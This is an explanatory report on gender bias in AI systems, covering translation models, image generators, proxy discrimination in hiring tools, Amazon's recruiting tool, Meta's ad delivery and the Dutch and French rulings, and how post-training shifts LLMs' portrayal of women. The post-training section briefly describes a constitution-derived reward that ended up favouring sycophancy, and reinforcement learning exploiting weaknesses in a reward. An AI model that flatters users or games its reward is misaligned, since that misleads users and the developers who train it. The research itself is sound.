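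Drawing many random translations of the same sentence helps to separate how strongly a system favours one gender from the effect of always choosing the likeliest output. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026) drew 128 translations of each sentence in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. One sentence described a mechanic who called to say that "they" had completed a repair. OPUS-MT, a widely used set of open translation models, made the mechanic masculine every time in Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. Even when the sentence said "she", only 43 of the 128 Spanish translations used the feminine.

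The model's probabilities were therefore already skewed strongly towards men, and picking the likeliest answer was not the only cause of the imbalance. The skew may not have been total, though, because the researchers' sampling method excluded unlikely words using a cut-off of 0.2, so a feminine form with a 15 percent chance might never have appeared.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested a version of OPUS-MT after removing the gender direction from its occupation embeddings, using the kind of method Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed. The mechanic called "they" stayed masculine in Spanish, French and Russian, but in Ukrainian changed from always masculine to always feminine.

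A newer language model, Tower+, behaved more as the researchers wanted. In every language they tested, its translations varied more when the English left gender open than when a pronoun settled it. In French, its uncertainty score rose from 2.72 when gender was settled to 3.46 when it was open, while OPUS-MT's fell from 1.79 to 1.43. These scores measure variation in the whole sentence, so differences in gender account for only part of them.

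Some commercial translation systems avoid choosing a gender by showing every version. This works for one person, but the sentence about the six people entering the bar would require 2⁶, or 64, translations.

### Image generators and the captions they learn from

A prompt such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" also leaves gender open. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared images from Stable Diffusion with its training images for 62 occupations. They generated 500 images for each occupation with each of four prompts, and used CLIP to label the people as female or male. Amplification for an occupation is the change in distance from an even split:

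|women's percentage in generated images − 50| − |women's percentage in training images − 50|

Women were 25 percent of the engineers in the training images and 10 percent in the generated ones, an amplification of 15 points. The average across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, excluding occupations whose majority gender changed between the two sets.

However, the training captions differed from the prompts in that almost 60 percent stated a gender. They did so more often when the gender was unexpected. Captions mentioned gender for 68 percent of the female mechanics but only 30 percent of the male ones. Pictures whose captions say only "mechanic" or "engineer" therefore show men more often than the full set does. Women made up 10 percent of the engineers whose captions had no gender words, the same share as in the generated images.

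The researchers repeated the comparison with training captions that were closer to the prompts:

| Captions compared with the generated images | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Most similar and without gender words | 4.35 points |
| The same captions used as prompts | 0.68 points |

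Matching the captions to the prompts removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The figure of 0.68 understates the model's amplification, because many of those captions include gender words and the model nearly always followed them. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05 points. The remaining amplification varied with the wording of the prompt. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

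Stable Diffusion builds each image from random noise, so it can produce different people from the same prompt and does not have to choose the likelier gender every time. This may explain why it amplified so little once the texts matched. Seshadri and colleagues tested versions from 2022, so their figures are weak evidence about current image and video generators.

A user who types "engineer" gets nine men in every ten pictures whether the model amplified its data or copied the captions that leave gender out, but the cause affects how developers can fix the problem. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use, which would reduce the mismatch but would not add any women to the pictures.

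## How systems that never see gender can still discriminate

An employer worried about gender bias might delete the gender field from its records before training a model on them. Other fields and the wording of CVs can still act as proxies for gender.

### How a proxy works

Suppose 800 men and 200 women, equally able on average, applied to a firm. The firm hired 30 percent of the men and 15 percent of the women. Forty of the women who applied listed a women's sports team on their CVs, and none of the men did. The firm now deletes names and gender from these applications and trains a model on them to predict which applicants it hired.

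For any feature x of a CV, the hiring rate is a mixture of the rates for women and men who have that feature:

P(hired | x) = P(hired | x, woman) × P(woman | x) + P(hired | x, man) × P(man | x)

Everyone who listed the team is a woman, so their rate is 15 percent. One in six of the other 960 applicants is a woman, so their rate is 0.15 × 1/6 + 0.30 × 5/6, or 27.5 percent. A model that fits the records well will therefore score an applicant who mentions the team a little over half as high as one who doesn't.

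This happens only if the feature is more common in one gender and past outcomes also differ by gender among otherwise similar people. If the firm had hired women and men at the same rate, the team would still reveal gender, but it would not change the score.

Deleting gender narrows the gap in average scores in this example. The model cannot distinguish the other 160 women from the men, so women's average score is 25 percent and men's is 27.5 percent, a gap of 2.5 points compared with 15 in the firm's own decisions. But if the firm interviews only people who score above 20 percent, it interviews all of the men and 80 percent of the women, a gap of 20 points. Removing the sports team as well would close this gap, unless the CVs contained other proxies, such as the name of a women's college or a career break.

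### Gender cues in recommendation letters

In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) measured how well gender can be predicted from a text after the obvious signs are removed. They used 8,992 letters recommending applicants to an American training programme for anaesthetists, 69 percent of them for men. They replaced names with placeholders and changed male words to their female counterparts, so "he" became "she" and "father" became "mother". They then trained three language models to predict each applicant's self-reported gender.

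On the original letters, a small model called DistilBERT identified gender correctly 99.9 percent of the time. After the replacements, its accuracy was 63.3 percent, and the other two models, RoBERTa and Llama 2, scored about 61 percent. The paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 68 percent, which does not match its results for these letters. A program that always answered "male" would be right 69 percent of the time, although the researchers call 63 percent well above chance.

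A better measure is the average of the accuracy on women's letters and the accuracy on men's, which is 50 percent for any program that ignores the text. By this measure, the models did find some gender cues:

| DistilBERT's results | Overall accuracy | Average of accuracy on women and on men |
|---|---|---|
| Original letters | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Obvious gender words replaced | 63.3% | 57.3% |
| Words that most influenced the models also hidden | 59.7% | 56.0% |
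| Words most distinctive of each gender's letters also hidden | 61.0% | 57.0% |
| Always answering "male" | 69.0% | 50.0% |

Words that suggested the applicant was a woman included "humanitarian", "delightful", "wonderful" and "children". Words that suggested a man included "military", "combat", "respectful" and "humble". Some of these words describe the writer's impression of the applicant, but others describe experience. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that hiding these words also hides applicants' qualities and achievements.

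Individual words were unreliable cues. The word "leadership" was slightly more typical of women's letters, yet hiding it changed DistilBERT's answer from male to female nine times and from female to male only three times. With the cue words hidden, Llama 2 scored like a model that answers "male" almost every time, so the large change in its scores may not show that it had relied on those words.

The invented firm's hiring rates can illustrate how much such weak cues could matter. When DistilBERT labelled a letter "female", the applicant was a woman 41 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent when it labelled a letter "male". Putting these shares into the formula gives scores of 23.8 and 26.0 percent. Because the labels are so often wrong, women's average score would be only about 0.3 points below men's, a small fraction of the 15-point gap in the firm's decisions. A stronger model might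 find more cues, and CVs may contain clearer ones. Even CVs written by a language model can differ by gender, as those written by GPT-4o mini did in age and experience.

The researchers had no data on which applicants the programme accepted, so their results show that the letters contain gender cues but not that the cues affected anyone's chances.

### What the model learns to predict

Whether a proxy does harm depends heavily on the target variable. "Was hired" records a recruiter's decision, while "got a good review" records a manager's opinion and is available only for people the firm hired. Either can be biased in the same way as the human CV ratings in Suresh and Guttag's example.

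Changing what a model is trained to predict can reverse the direction of its bias. If recruiters held women to a higher standard, the women they hired may be better at the job than the men. A model trained to predict hiring would then mark down CVs that appear to be from women, while one trained to predict employees' sales could mark them up. The second model's weakness is that it has no sales data for the people the firm rejected.

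Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is the best-known case of a model learning from a company's past recruitment. The original report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) by the Reuters journalist Jeffrey Dastin, relies on five anonymous sources who knew the project. According to them, Amazon began building programs in 2014 that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and locations and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The team trained the models on ten years of CVs sent to the company, mostly by men.

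By 2015, Amazon had realised that its CV-rating tool was not gender-neutral for technical jobs. The tool penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the programs neutral towards the terms it had found, but they could still have discriminated through other terms. Amazon had disbanded the project team by early 2017.

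Later accounts often go beyond this. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool that discriminated against women* gives the risk of further discrimination as the reason Amazon dropped the tool. Dastin's sources said executives had lost hope in the project, and that the tool often recommended unqualified people, with almost random results. The tool's effect on hiring is also unclear. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Dastin reports no case of a woman being denied a job because of it.

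The usual explanation is that the tool learned from men's CVs and so favoured men. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that a tool that selects CVs like those in its training data is almost bound to reproduce the existing workforce. This is plausible, but Dastin does not report what the models were trained to predict. If they predicted hiring decisions, a shortage of women among the applicants would not alone explain the penalty, because "women's" would lower the predicted hiring rate only if the women who used it had been hired less often. If the models instead scored how closely a CV resembled past ones, any word that was rare among men could have counted against an applicant.

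### How an advert wins a place on the screen

Advertising systems usually predict what people will do, such as whether they will click. A company that wants to advertise a job on Facebook, which belongs to Meta, chooses an audience, a budget and a goal such as clicks. Meta normally bids on the company's behalf. Each time there is space for an advert on someone's screen, the system runs an auction among all the adverts aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

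total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that the person will do what the advertiser wants. The quality score rates the advert's content, such as its text and picture. Meta's machine learning controls all three numbers, and advertisers don't see them.

Suppose an advert for a mechanic's job competes for one man and one woman, and the system predicts that the man is three times as likely to click:

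| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Bid for the job advert | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Estimated action rate | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quality score | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total value of the job advert | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Total value of the best rival advert | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Advert shown | Job | Rival |

If every man and woman in the audience were like these two, only men would see the job. But if everyone saw it and the predictions were right, women would make a quarter of the clicks. The auction turns a difference in probability into an all-or-nothing outcome, much as a decision threshold does.

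The same result can happen even when women and men are equally interested. If the estimated action rate is 0.02 for both, the job advert has a total value of 0.05 for each. If shops compete harder for women's attention, the best rival advert might be worth 0.04 for the man and 0.06 for the woman, so again only the man sees the job. The employer could reach the woman by bidding more than 2.50, but a system that tries to get the most clicks from a fixed budget will tend to spend it on men, who cost less to reach.

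Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, tested adverts for careers in science and technology that were meant to be gender-neutral. Fewer women than men saw them because younger women were more expensive to reach. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, found that Facebook's own predictions about who would find an advert relevant also affected who saw it. Imana and colleagues explain that Ali's team ran pairs of adverts to separate the effect of the platform's choices from that of the advertiser's targeting. The team found differences by gender and race in who saw the adverts.

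The campaign group Global Witness posted real job adverts on Facebook in the United Kingdom without targeting either gender. Men were 96 percent of the people who saw an advert for mechanics and 75 percent of those who saw one for pilots. Women were 95 percent of the people who saw an advert for nursery nurses and 77 percent of those who saw one for psychologists. Price alone is unlikely to explain this, because a higher price for reaching women should push every advert towards men. Differences in how men and women were predicted to respond to each job fit the results better.

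A University of Southern California audit found gender bias in how Facebook delivered job adverts but no evidence of it at LinkedIn, according to AppleMagazine. Aleksandra Korolova, one of the researchers, suggested that LinkedIn might be better at suppressing bias, or that Facebook might be better at detecting and perpetuating real gender differences in its users' behaviour.

### The Dutch and French findings against Meta

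Global Witness's tests led to complaints in the Netherlands and France. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish company had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job adverts to Dutch Facebook users. Indirect discrimination is an apparently neutral practice that disproportionately affects one gender. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports the results of the tests behind the complaint, which were run in several countries. Men were 90.9 percent of the people shown adverts for jobs stereotypically held by men, and women were 78.6 percent of those shown adverts for jobs stereotypically held by women.

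The Institute accepted these results as enough to presume discrimination, so Meta had to disprove it and failed, according to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a summary by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira. The Institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it. Shifting the burden of proof on the basis of results matters for outside auditors, who can measure who sees an advert but cannot inspect the model that chose those viewers.

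Meta's system was not strictly blind to gender. Meta acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm used data such as age, interests, location and gender, according to Berty Bannor in Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026). Bannor is a legal specialist at Bureau Clara Wichmann, the Dutch women's rights group behind the complaint. The Institute did not find age discrimination, although Global Witness had found that some age groups saw the adverts more than others.

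Meta argued throughout the Dutch case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. It also said, in a statement quoted by MediaLaws, that it doesn't let advertisers target job adverts by gender. But that restriction covers only the audience an advertiser chooses. Global Witness had not targeted its adverts by gender, and the differences arose afterwards, when Meta's system chose whom to show the adverts to.

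The French equality body, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Meta's system treats Facebook users differently because of their gender and that this is indirect discrimination, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). It recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and, Anadolu Agency reports, gave the company three months. Meta rejected the ruling in early November. The Anadolu Agency article, published about a year after the ruling, mentions no change to Meta's system in response to either finding.

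### What Meta changed in the United States

Meta had already built a correction for American housing adverts under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. It later extended this Variance Reduction System to job and credit adverts. For gender, the system compares women's and men's shares of an advert's views with their shares of all advert views among the people eligible to see it:

variance = ½ × (|women's eligible share − women's actual share| + |men's eligible share − men's actual share|)

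If women account for half of the eligible views but only 9 percent of the actual views, the variance is 41 percent. The settlement limits the variance to 10 percent for about nine in ten housing adverts with at least 1,000 views.

When the shares differ too much, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids. The part that adjusts the bids doesn't receive anyone's gender, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that, if the system works, the effect is the same as using gender directly. Measuring the difference in shares still depends on the gender that users report.

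With the mechanic's advert, the system could remove the gap by more than doubling the bid for the woman, so that both people see the job, or by cutting the bid for the man by more than a third, so that neither does. Imana and colleagues call the second outcome levelling down and point out that the settlement permits it. The settlement also counts views rather than people, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal.

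Imana and colleagues tested the system by running 36 pairs of otherwise identical adverts, one with the correction and one without. With the correction, adverts reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.0 percent. The correction worked well for race in adverts labelled as housing. There was less to correct for gender, since the variance was below 5 percent in 15 of 18 pairs even without the correction. Some of the adverts were for golf and a hair product, chosen for their gender stereotypes, so advertising something stereotyped does not always lead to a large gender gap in delivery.

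None of these adverts offered a job. The researchers labelled the hair product advert as a job advert to turn on Meta's voluntary correction, but its racial imbalance stayed close to the uncorrected level. They did not report the same comparison for gender, so it is unclear how well the correction would work on the mechanic and nursery nurse adverts.

### Comparing AI with human recruiters

A gender gap in a model's decisions does not show that an employer would do better without the model. At the invented firm, the model had a smaller gap than the recruiters in average scores but a larger one after the cut-off. Making that comparison required knowing what the recruiters had done. Dastin's report on Amazon does not compare the model with recruiters.

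*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports two field experiments from 2021 and 2022. The researchers advertised a real web developer job and used a commercial AI tool to score the applicants. In the first experiment, they told a randomly chosen group of applicants that AI would assess them and told the rest that a hiring team would. The gender gap in completing the application was 36 percent smaller in the AI group, because more women and fewer men finished. Surveys suggested that this was partly because women expected less bias from AI than from people.

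In the second experiment, technology-sector workers evaluated the applications. The researchers randomly varied whether the evaluators saw the AI scores and whether they saw names that revealed gender. Without AI scores, evaluators who saw the names rated women substantially lower than men, while those who did not see them rated women and men equally. When evaluators saw both the names and the AI scores, the gap disappeared.

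Hiding gender worked here because the evaluators seem to have reacted to the names themselves. A model trained on their past ratings could still penalise other details that correlate with gender.

Avery and colleagues combined both experiments and found that AI increased women's representation by 30 percent at the midpoint of the evaluators' rankings and by 160 percent at the 90th percentile, where employers are most likely to look for candidates. These results come from one tool and one kind of job, and a tool that scored women lower could have led the evaluators to rate them lower too. But the researchers calculated that the tool would have to be substantially biased against women before using it led to less gender diversity than relying on human evaluators alone.

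## How post-training changes a language model's treatment of gender

Hiring and advertising models learn to predict past decisions and clicks. Post-training instead teaches a language model to produce answers that somebody judges to be good. It changed OLMo 7B, the model trained on the Dolma corpus, from underrepresenting women in its texts about workers to overrepresenting them, and the training data did not obviously explain why.

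### Where gender can enter

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning. They collect requests with example answers, written by people or other models, and train the base model to predict the answers token by token. The answers influence how the model treats gender through the people they depict, such as a woman in a sample story about an engineer, and through refusals to stereotype.

In preference optimisation, raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The raters can be people or models. One method uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, give the usual loss for one comparison, where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to request x:

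loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

The function σ converts the difference between two answers' scores into a probability. If one answer scores 1 point higher, there is a 73 percent chance that raters would prefer it. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Raters record which answer they prefer but not why, so if they like clear writing and also slightly prefer answers in which nurses are women, the reward model can learn both preferences.

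Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly. Let p be the probability that the model now gives an answer, and p₀ the probability it gave before this stage:

loss = −log σ(β [log(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

The constant β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is often the last stage of post-training. The model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and training makes successful attempts more likely. No rater judges these answers, so a rater's gendered preferences cannot directly influence the training. But the training changes parameters that the model also uses to write about people.

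Developers can use written rules at several stages of post-training. For example, they can have a model rank answers according to a constitution, a document that sets out how an assistant should behave. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, did this with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Yet when the researchers fitted a reward to rankings by the model Gemma 3, sycophancy raised an answer's score. A rule against gender stereotypes could fail in the same way.

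### Learning from examples and from preferences

Writers tend to describe women with communal words such as "caring" and men with agentic ones such as "ambitious". In *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, Mahesh (2025) tried to teach Llama-3.1-8B to use both kinds of word for everyone. The model had to complete openings such as "The nurse was" using at least one of ten listed agentic words and at least one of ten listed communal words. Mahesh fine-tuned one copy on 750 example sentences and trained another by direct preference optimization (DPO) on 750 pairs, in which the preferred sentence used both kinds of word and the rejected one did not.

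The fine-tuned copy used words from both lists 99.9 percent of the time, while the DPO copy did so about 4.5 percent of the time. Two thirds of the DPO copy's sentences contained no word from either list. Mahesh concludes that preference learning cannot teach a model to meet two requirements at once.

The loss formula suggests a narrower explanation. The DPO loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other, so it can fall because the rejected sentence becomes less likely, even if the preferred one stays rare. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the examples, which here came from 18 templates filled with the words that the test counted. Mahesh also used a learning rate four times as high for fine-tuning as for DPO. Developers usually apply DPO to a model that has already learned the task from examples, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the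 two methods work together.

The test also never compares women with men. A model could pass it every time and still make all its engineers men.

### What reward models prefer

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested reward models on pairs of sentences from StereoSet, where one sentence fits a stereotype and the other goes against it. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred the gender stereotype and none preferred the opposite. The reward model ArmoRM preferred the stereotyped sentence in about two thirds of the gender pairs.

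A second test, WinoGender, used sentences about workers that differed only in the pronoun. Six of the 16 models preferred the male version overall, four preferred the female version, and six had no clear preference, including ArmoRM, despite its strong preference for stereotypes. Skywork preferred the male version in about 73 percent of pairs, but only 61 percent when the researchers added an instruction to complete the text. Eurus preferred the female version in about 65 percent, and preferred a neutral version to either.

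These results make it harder to explain a general shift towards women. If language models simply absorbed the preferences of their reward models, their texts should become more stereotyped, and the number of women in them could rise or fall. But Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train any language models with these reward models, so they could not check this.

Reward models can also score the same answer differently depending on whom it concerns. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) added short phrases identifying a person's group to answers and found gender and racial bias in reward models trained on several open datasets. Demir and colleagues found that a Skywork reward model scored identical answers higher when the prompt described a man.

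GRPO, a common training method, cancels part of this bias because it compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. If the reward model gives every answer about a man an extra point, the extra points make no difference. But if it prefers a warm tone for women and a direct list of steps for men, the language model learns to write differently for each. Demir and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups.

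Their remedy uses pairs of prompts that differ only in gender or race, where that difference should not affect the answer. To compare the answers to a woman's and a man's prompt, they swap the gendered words in the answer to the man's prompt and score both answers under the woman's prompt. They then do the reverse and penalise any gap in average scores. This reduced the differences while preserving the overall quality of the answers.

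Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to trace how bias passes from raters to the finished model. Their models had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, and the researchers changed a growing share of the labels to favour the stereotypical job. Language models trained with ordinary reward models then made more stereotyped recommendations, even about films, which the training had not covered.

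The planted bias had little effect when the researchers replaced the reward model with a rubric based on the constitution. The rubric scores behaviours separately, including whether an answer treats similar people differently, but none of its items measures which gender benefits, so a preference for stereotypical jobs has few ways to affect the score. The researchers fine-tuned their models on the highest-scoring answers, so it is unclear whether the rubric would also limit the bias under reinforcement learning, which is better at exploiting weaknesses in a reward.

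Image generators have a similar problem. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that image reward models score pictures differently depending on the race and gender of the people shown, and that training a generator to raise those scores changes who appears in its pictures.

### Following OLMo 3 through its training

OLMo 3's developers released the model's training data and a checkpoint from each stage, so Gadhia and colleagues could follow its treatment of gender through post-training. They tested the 7-billion-parameter base model and the checkpoints that followed supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR.

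Each checkpoint wrote short narratives about fictional workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university education. The prompt specified the worker's gender in one setting but not in the other. Repeated runs at four temperatures produced 9,600 narratives per setting, or 19,200 in total. Another language model then classified the worker's gender in the narratives where the prompt had not specified it. On narratives with a specified gender, it was correct 90.5 percent of the time.

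The researchers report the results as odds, the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man. The last three columns of the table show their odds ratios applied to three hypothetical jobs, for which the base model writes about women 2, 50 and 90 percent of the time.

| Checkpoint | Odds of a woman, relative to base | 95% confidence interval | 2% job | 50% job | 90% job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
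| Base | 1 | | 2.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 4.5% | 69.8% | 95.4% |
| After DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 5.4% | 73.5% | 96.1% |
| After RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 6.0% | 75.8% | 96.6% |

Tripling the odds of a woman greatly raises the share of women in a balanced occupation but leaves a heavily male one heavily male. Across all checkpoints, the odds of a woman were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists. The statistical model behind these figures applies the same multiplier to every occupation, so it cannot be used to tell whether the ranking of occupations changed. But the researchers also plotted each occupation separately, and the most male-dominated ones remained the least likely to have a woman.

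The narratives overrepresented women, compared with the US workforce, in all but the most male-dominated occupations. The base model already did this for nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers considered, so post-training did not create the pattern. The earlier OLMo base model, by contrast, wrote about women less often than its training text did.

The evidence that post-training raised the odds of a woman is stronger than the evidence that every stage contributed. The confidence intervals for the three stages overlap widely. The largest rise came with supervised fine-tuning, where the prompt also changed from a text to continue to an instruction, as in the Dolma study. That change in wording may explain some of the rise, but it cannot explain the later ones.

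A university education doubled the odds that the worker was a woman, and a higher sampling temperature lowered them. The temperature effect would be expected if a woman was already the more likely choice for most occupations.

When the prompt stated the worker's gender, post-training affected the stories about women and men differently. Supervised fine-tuning increased the variety of content by 0.99 standard deviations in men's stories but by only 0.27 in women's. After the two later stages, women's stories were not significantly more varied than the base model's. They had started out 0.23 standard deviations more varied than men's and ended up about half a standard deviation less varied. By the final stage, however, positive tone had fallen less in women's stories (1.23 standard deviations) than in men's (1.63).

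The study covers one small model family, 15 occupations and English prompts, and its only workforce comparison is with the United States. It classifies people as female or male to match the official statistics, so it cannot show how post-training affects the way the model writes about non-binary people.

### What the fine-tuning data leaves unexplained

Copying from the fine-tuning examples would not explain why the odds of a woman more than doubled. Gadhia and colleagues found 7.7 percent more female words than male words in those examples, so copying them would give odds of only about 1.08 to 1. The examples also mostly associated occupations with men, which should have pushed the model the other way.

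This makes it unlikely that the overall balance of gendered words caused the shift, although the answers could still have caused it. The researchers classified the users' requests to find the gender linked to an occupation, but developers normally train a model to predict only the answers, which could have a different gender balance. An average over 2.1 million examples could also hide a few thousand stories about women at work, and such stories may affect the model's own stories more than gendered words in a recipe or a coding question do. If another model wrote those stories, it could have passed on its own tendency to favor female characters.

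Another possibility is that the model learned a general lesson from examples about fairness. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, examined the 110,295 safety examples in the same data and found that 5.8 percent mention gender, or about 6,400 examples (0.3 percent of the whole dataset). Some of these argue for women's equal standing, and a model might generalise from them to writing about women more often. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

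The preference pairs used for DPO, which Gadhia and colleagues did not examine, could have contributed to the later rise but not to the one after supervised fine-tuning. Retraining the base model once without the stories and once without the safety examples would directly test which removal shrinks the shift.

### More women, but much the same ranking of jobs

Other models show the same pattern as OLMo 3. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2, to write the opening of a story about a worker and give the character's full name. Each model wrote 75 openings for each of 106 occupations. The researchers inferred gender from the names using software that matched human labels in 98.8 percent of a sample of 3,000 stories.

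Women typically made up between 65 and just over 80 percent of a model's characters. They were at least 80 percent of the characters in 35 occupations, while men reached that share in only five. Most characters were women even in some occupations whose workforce is fairly balanced or leans male, such as law.

Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations from most male to most female and compared the order with US workforce figures and with people's ratings of occupational stereotypes. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of occupations that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All ten models matched the stereotypes more closely than the workforce, though the difference was often small. GPT-4o's tau was 0.57 for stereotypes and 0.54 for the workforce, so its ranking agreed with those rankings on about 78 and 77 percent of pairs,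 respectively. The comparison also relies on stereotype ratings from a study published in 2003.

To see whether post-training was responsible, the researchers ran the same test on GPT-2 XL, an older model that had no post-training, and found that 82 percent of its characters were men. This fits their explanation, but GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and training text. The OLMo 3 study is better evidence because its checkpoints share the same base model.

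Post-training can increase the number of women without weakening stereotypes, because multiplying the odds of a woman by the same amount for every job leaves the ranking of jobs by those odds unchanged. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured stereotyping more directly, by testing how often each of over 780 checkpoints from several model families preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that went against the stereotype. In a small version of OLMo 2, this preference rose most sharply in the first 7 percent of the initial training. The overall score then stayed fairly stable through all the stages of post-training.

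Yahia and colleagues also tested whether post-trained models still relied on the same internal patterns as their base models. They added noise to the word for the person or group in a sentence, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. Then they restored parts of the model's internal state, using either its own original values or its base model's. Both sets of values restored the preference about equally well, so the base model's representation of the stereotype still worked in the post-trained model.

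Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to address stereotypes during the initial training. They found that ordinary post-training leaves the stereotypes largely in place, but they did not test post-training designed to remove them. The internal experiments also used models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

The shift towards women also has limits. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that models' gender associations were more male when they wrote media content than when they answered direct questions, mainly with local-language prompts for India and Nigeria. One reason it gives for the contrast with Chen and colleagues' results is that Chen's team inferred gender from names rather than pronouns. If a model often reuses a few female names for main characters, a test based on names will find mostly women, whichever gender the model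 associates with the job.

Models that interpret pictures can also be biased toward seeing people as male. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that models declined to state the gender of an unclear figure when asked an open question. Less direct tests showed that they sometimes treated female figures as male, but never the reverse. The base model already had this bias, and post-training strengthened it.

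### Correction, overcorrection or new bias

The shift can be seen as a correction to the training text. A model that copied Dolma's shortage of women would underrepresent working women, and writing about more female scientists and engineers offsets this. Stories also don't have to match employment figures, which Gadhia and colleagues use as a reference point rather than a target.

Chen and colleagues lean towards the explanation that developers may have tried to make up for the shortage of women and gone too far, which could create a new stereotype that women dominate certain jobs. Overcorrection is a reasonable description of the results for lawyers, but the claim about what developers intended is speculation, and OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples offer little support for it.

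The shift can also count as a new bias, because it makes jobs associated with women, such as nursing and secretarial work, even more one-sided. In the table's example, tripling the odds of a woman cuts men's share of a mostly female job from 10 percent to 3.4 percent, while women's share of the most male job rises only from 2 to 6 percent. A correction aimed at stereotypes would add men to nursing as well as women to carpentry. The shift therefore corrects the overall shortage of women better than it corrects the stereotypes.

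When a model writes fiction, the possible harm is in how it portrays gender. The stakes are higher when it chooses between job applicants. Wang and colleagues found that post-training strengthened a preference for women in these choices.

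## How language models treat women and men in hiring and pay

Audits of language models in hiring have produced conflicting results. Wang and colleagues measured a preference for women, other audits found models that favour men, and a large study from November 2026 found almost no gender difference on average but clear differences within occupations. Most of these audits test general-purpose models, which, unlike Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, did not learn from one employer's past decisions.

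### How researchers audit a model with CVs

Economists have long tested employers by sending them matching applications under different names and counting the replies. A paired audit tests a language model in a similar way, and the auditor can repeat it tens of thousands of times. The auditor may ask the model to score one CV at a time, decide whether to offer an interview, or choose between two candidates.

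With yes-or-no answers, the result is a callback gap. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) defines it in percentage points as

gap = [P(yes | man) − P(yes | woman)] × 100

so a positive gap favours men. That audit covers 13 models, with 48,048 pairs of CVs for each. If a model says yes about half the time, chance alone will rarely produce a gap of more than 0.6 points in a sample that large, so the audit can detect differences too small for any single employer to notice.

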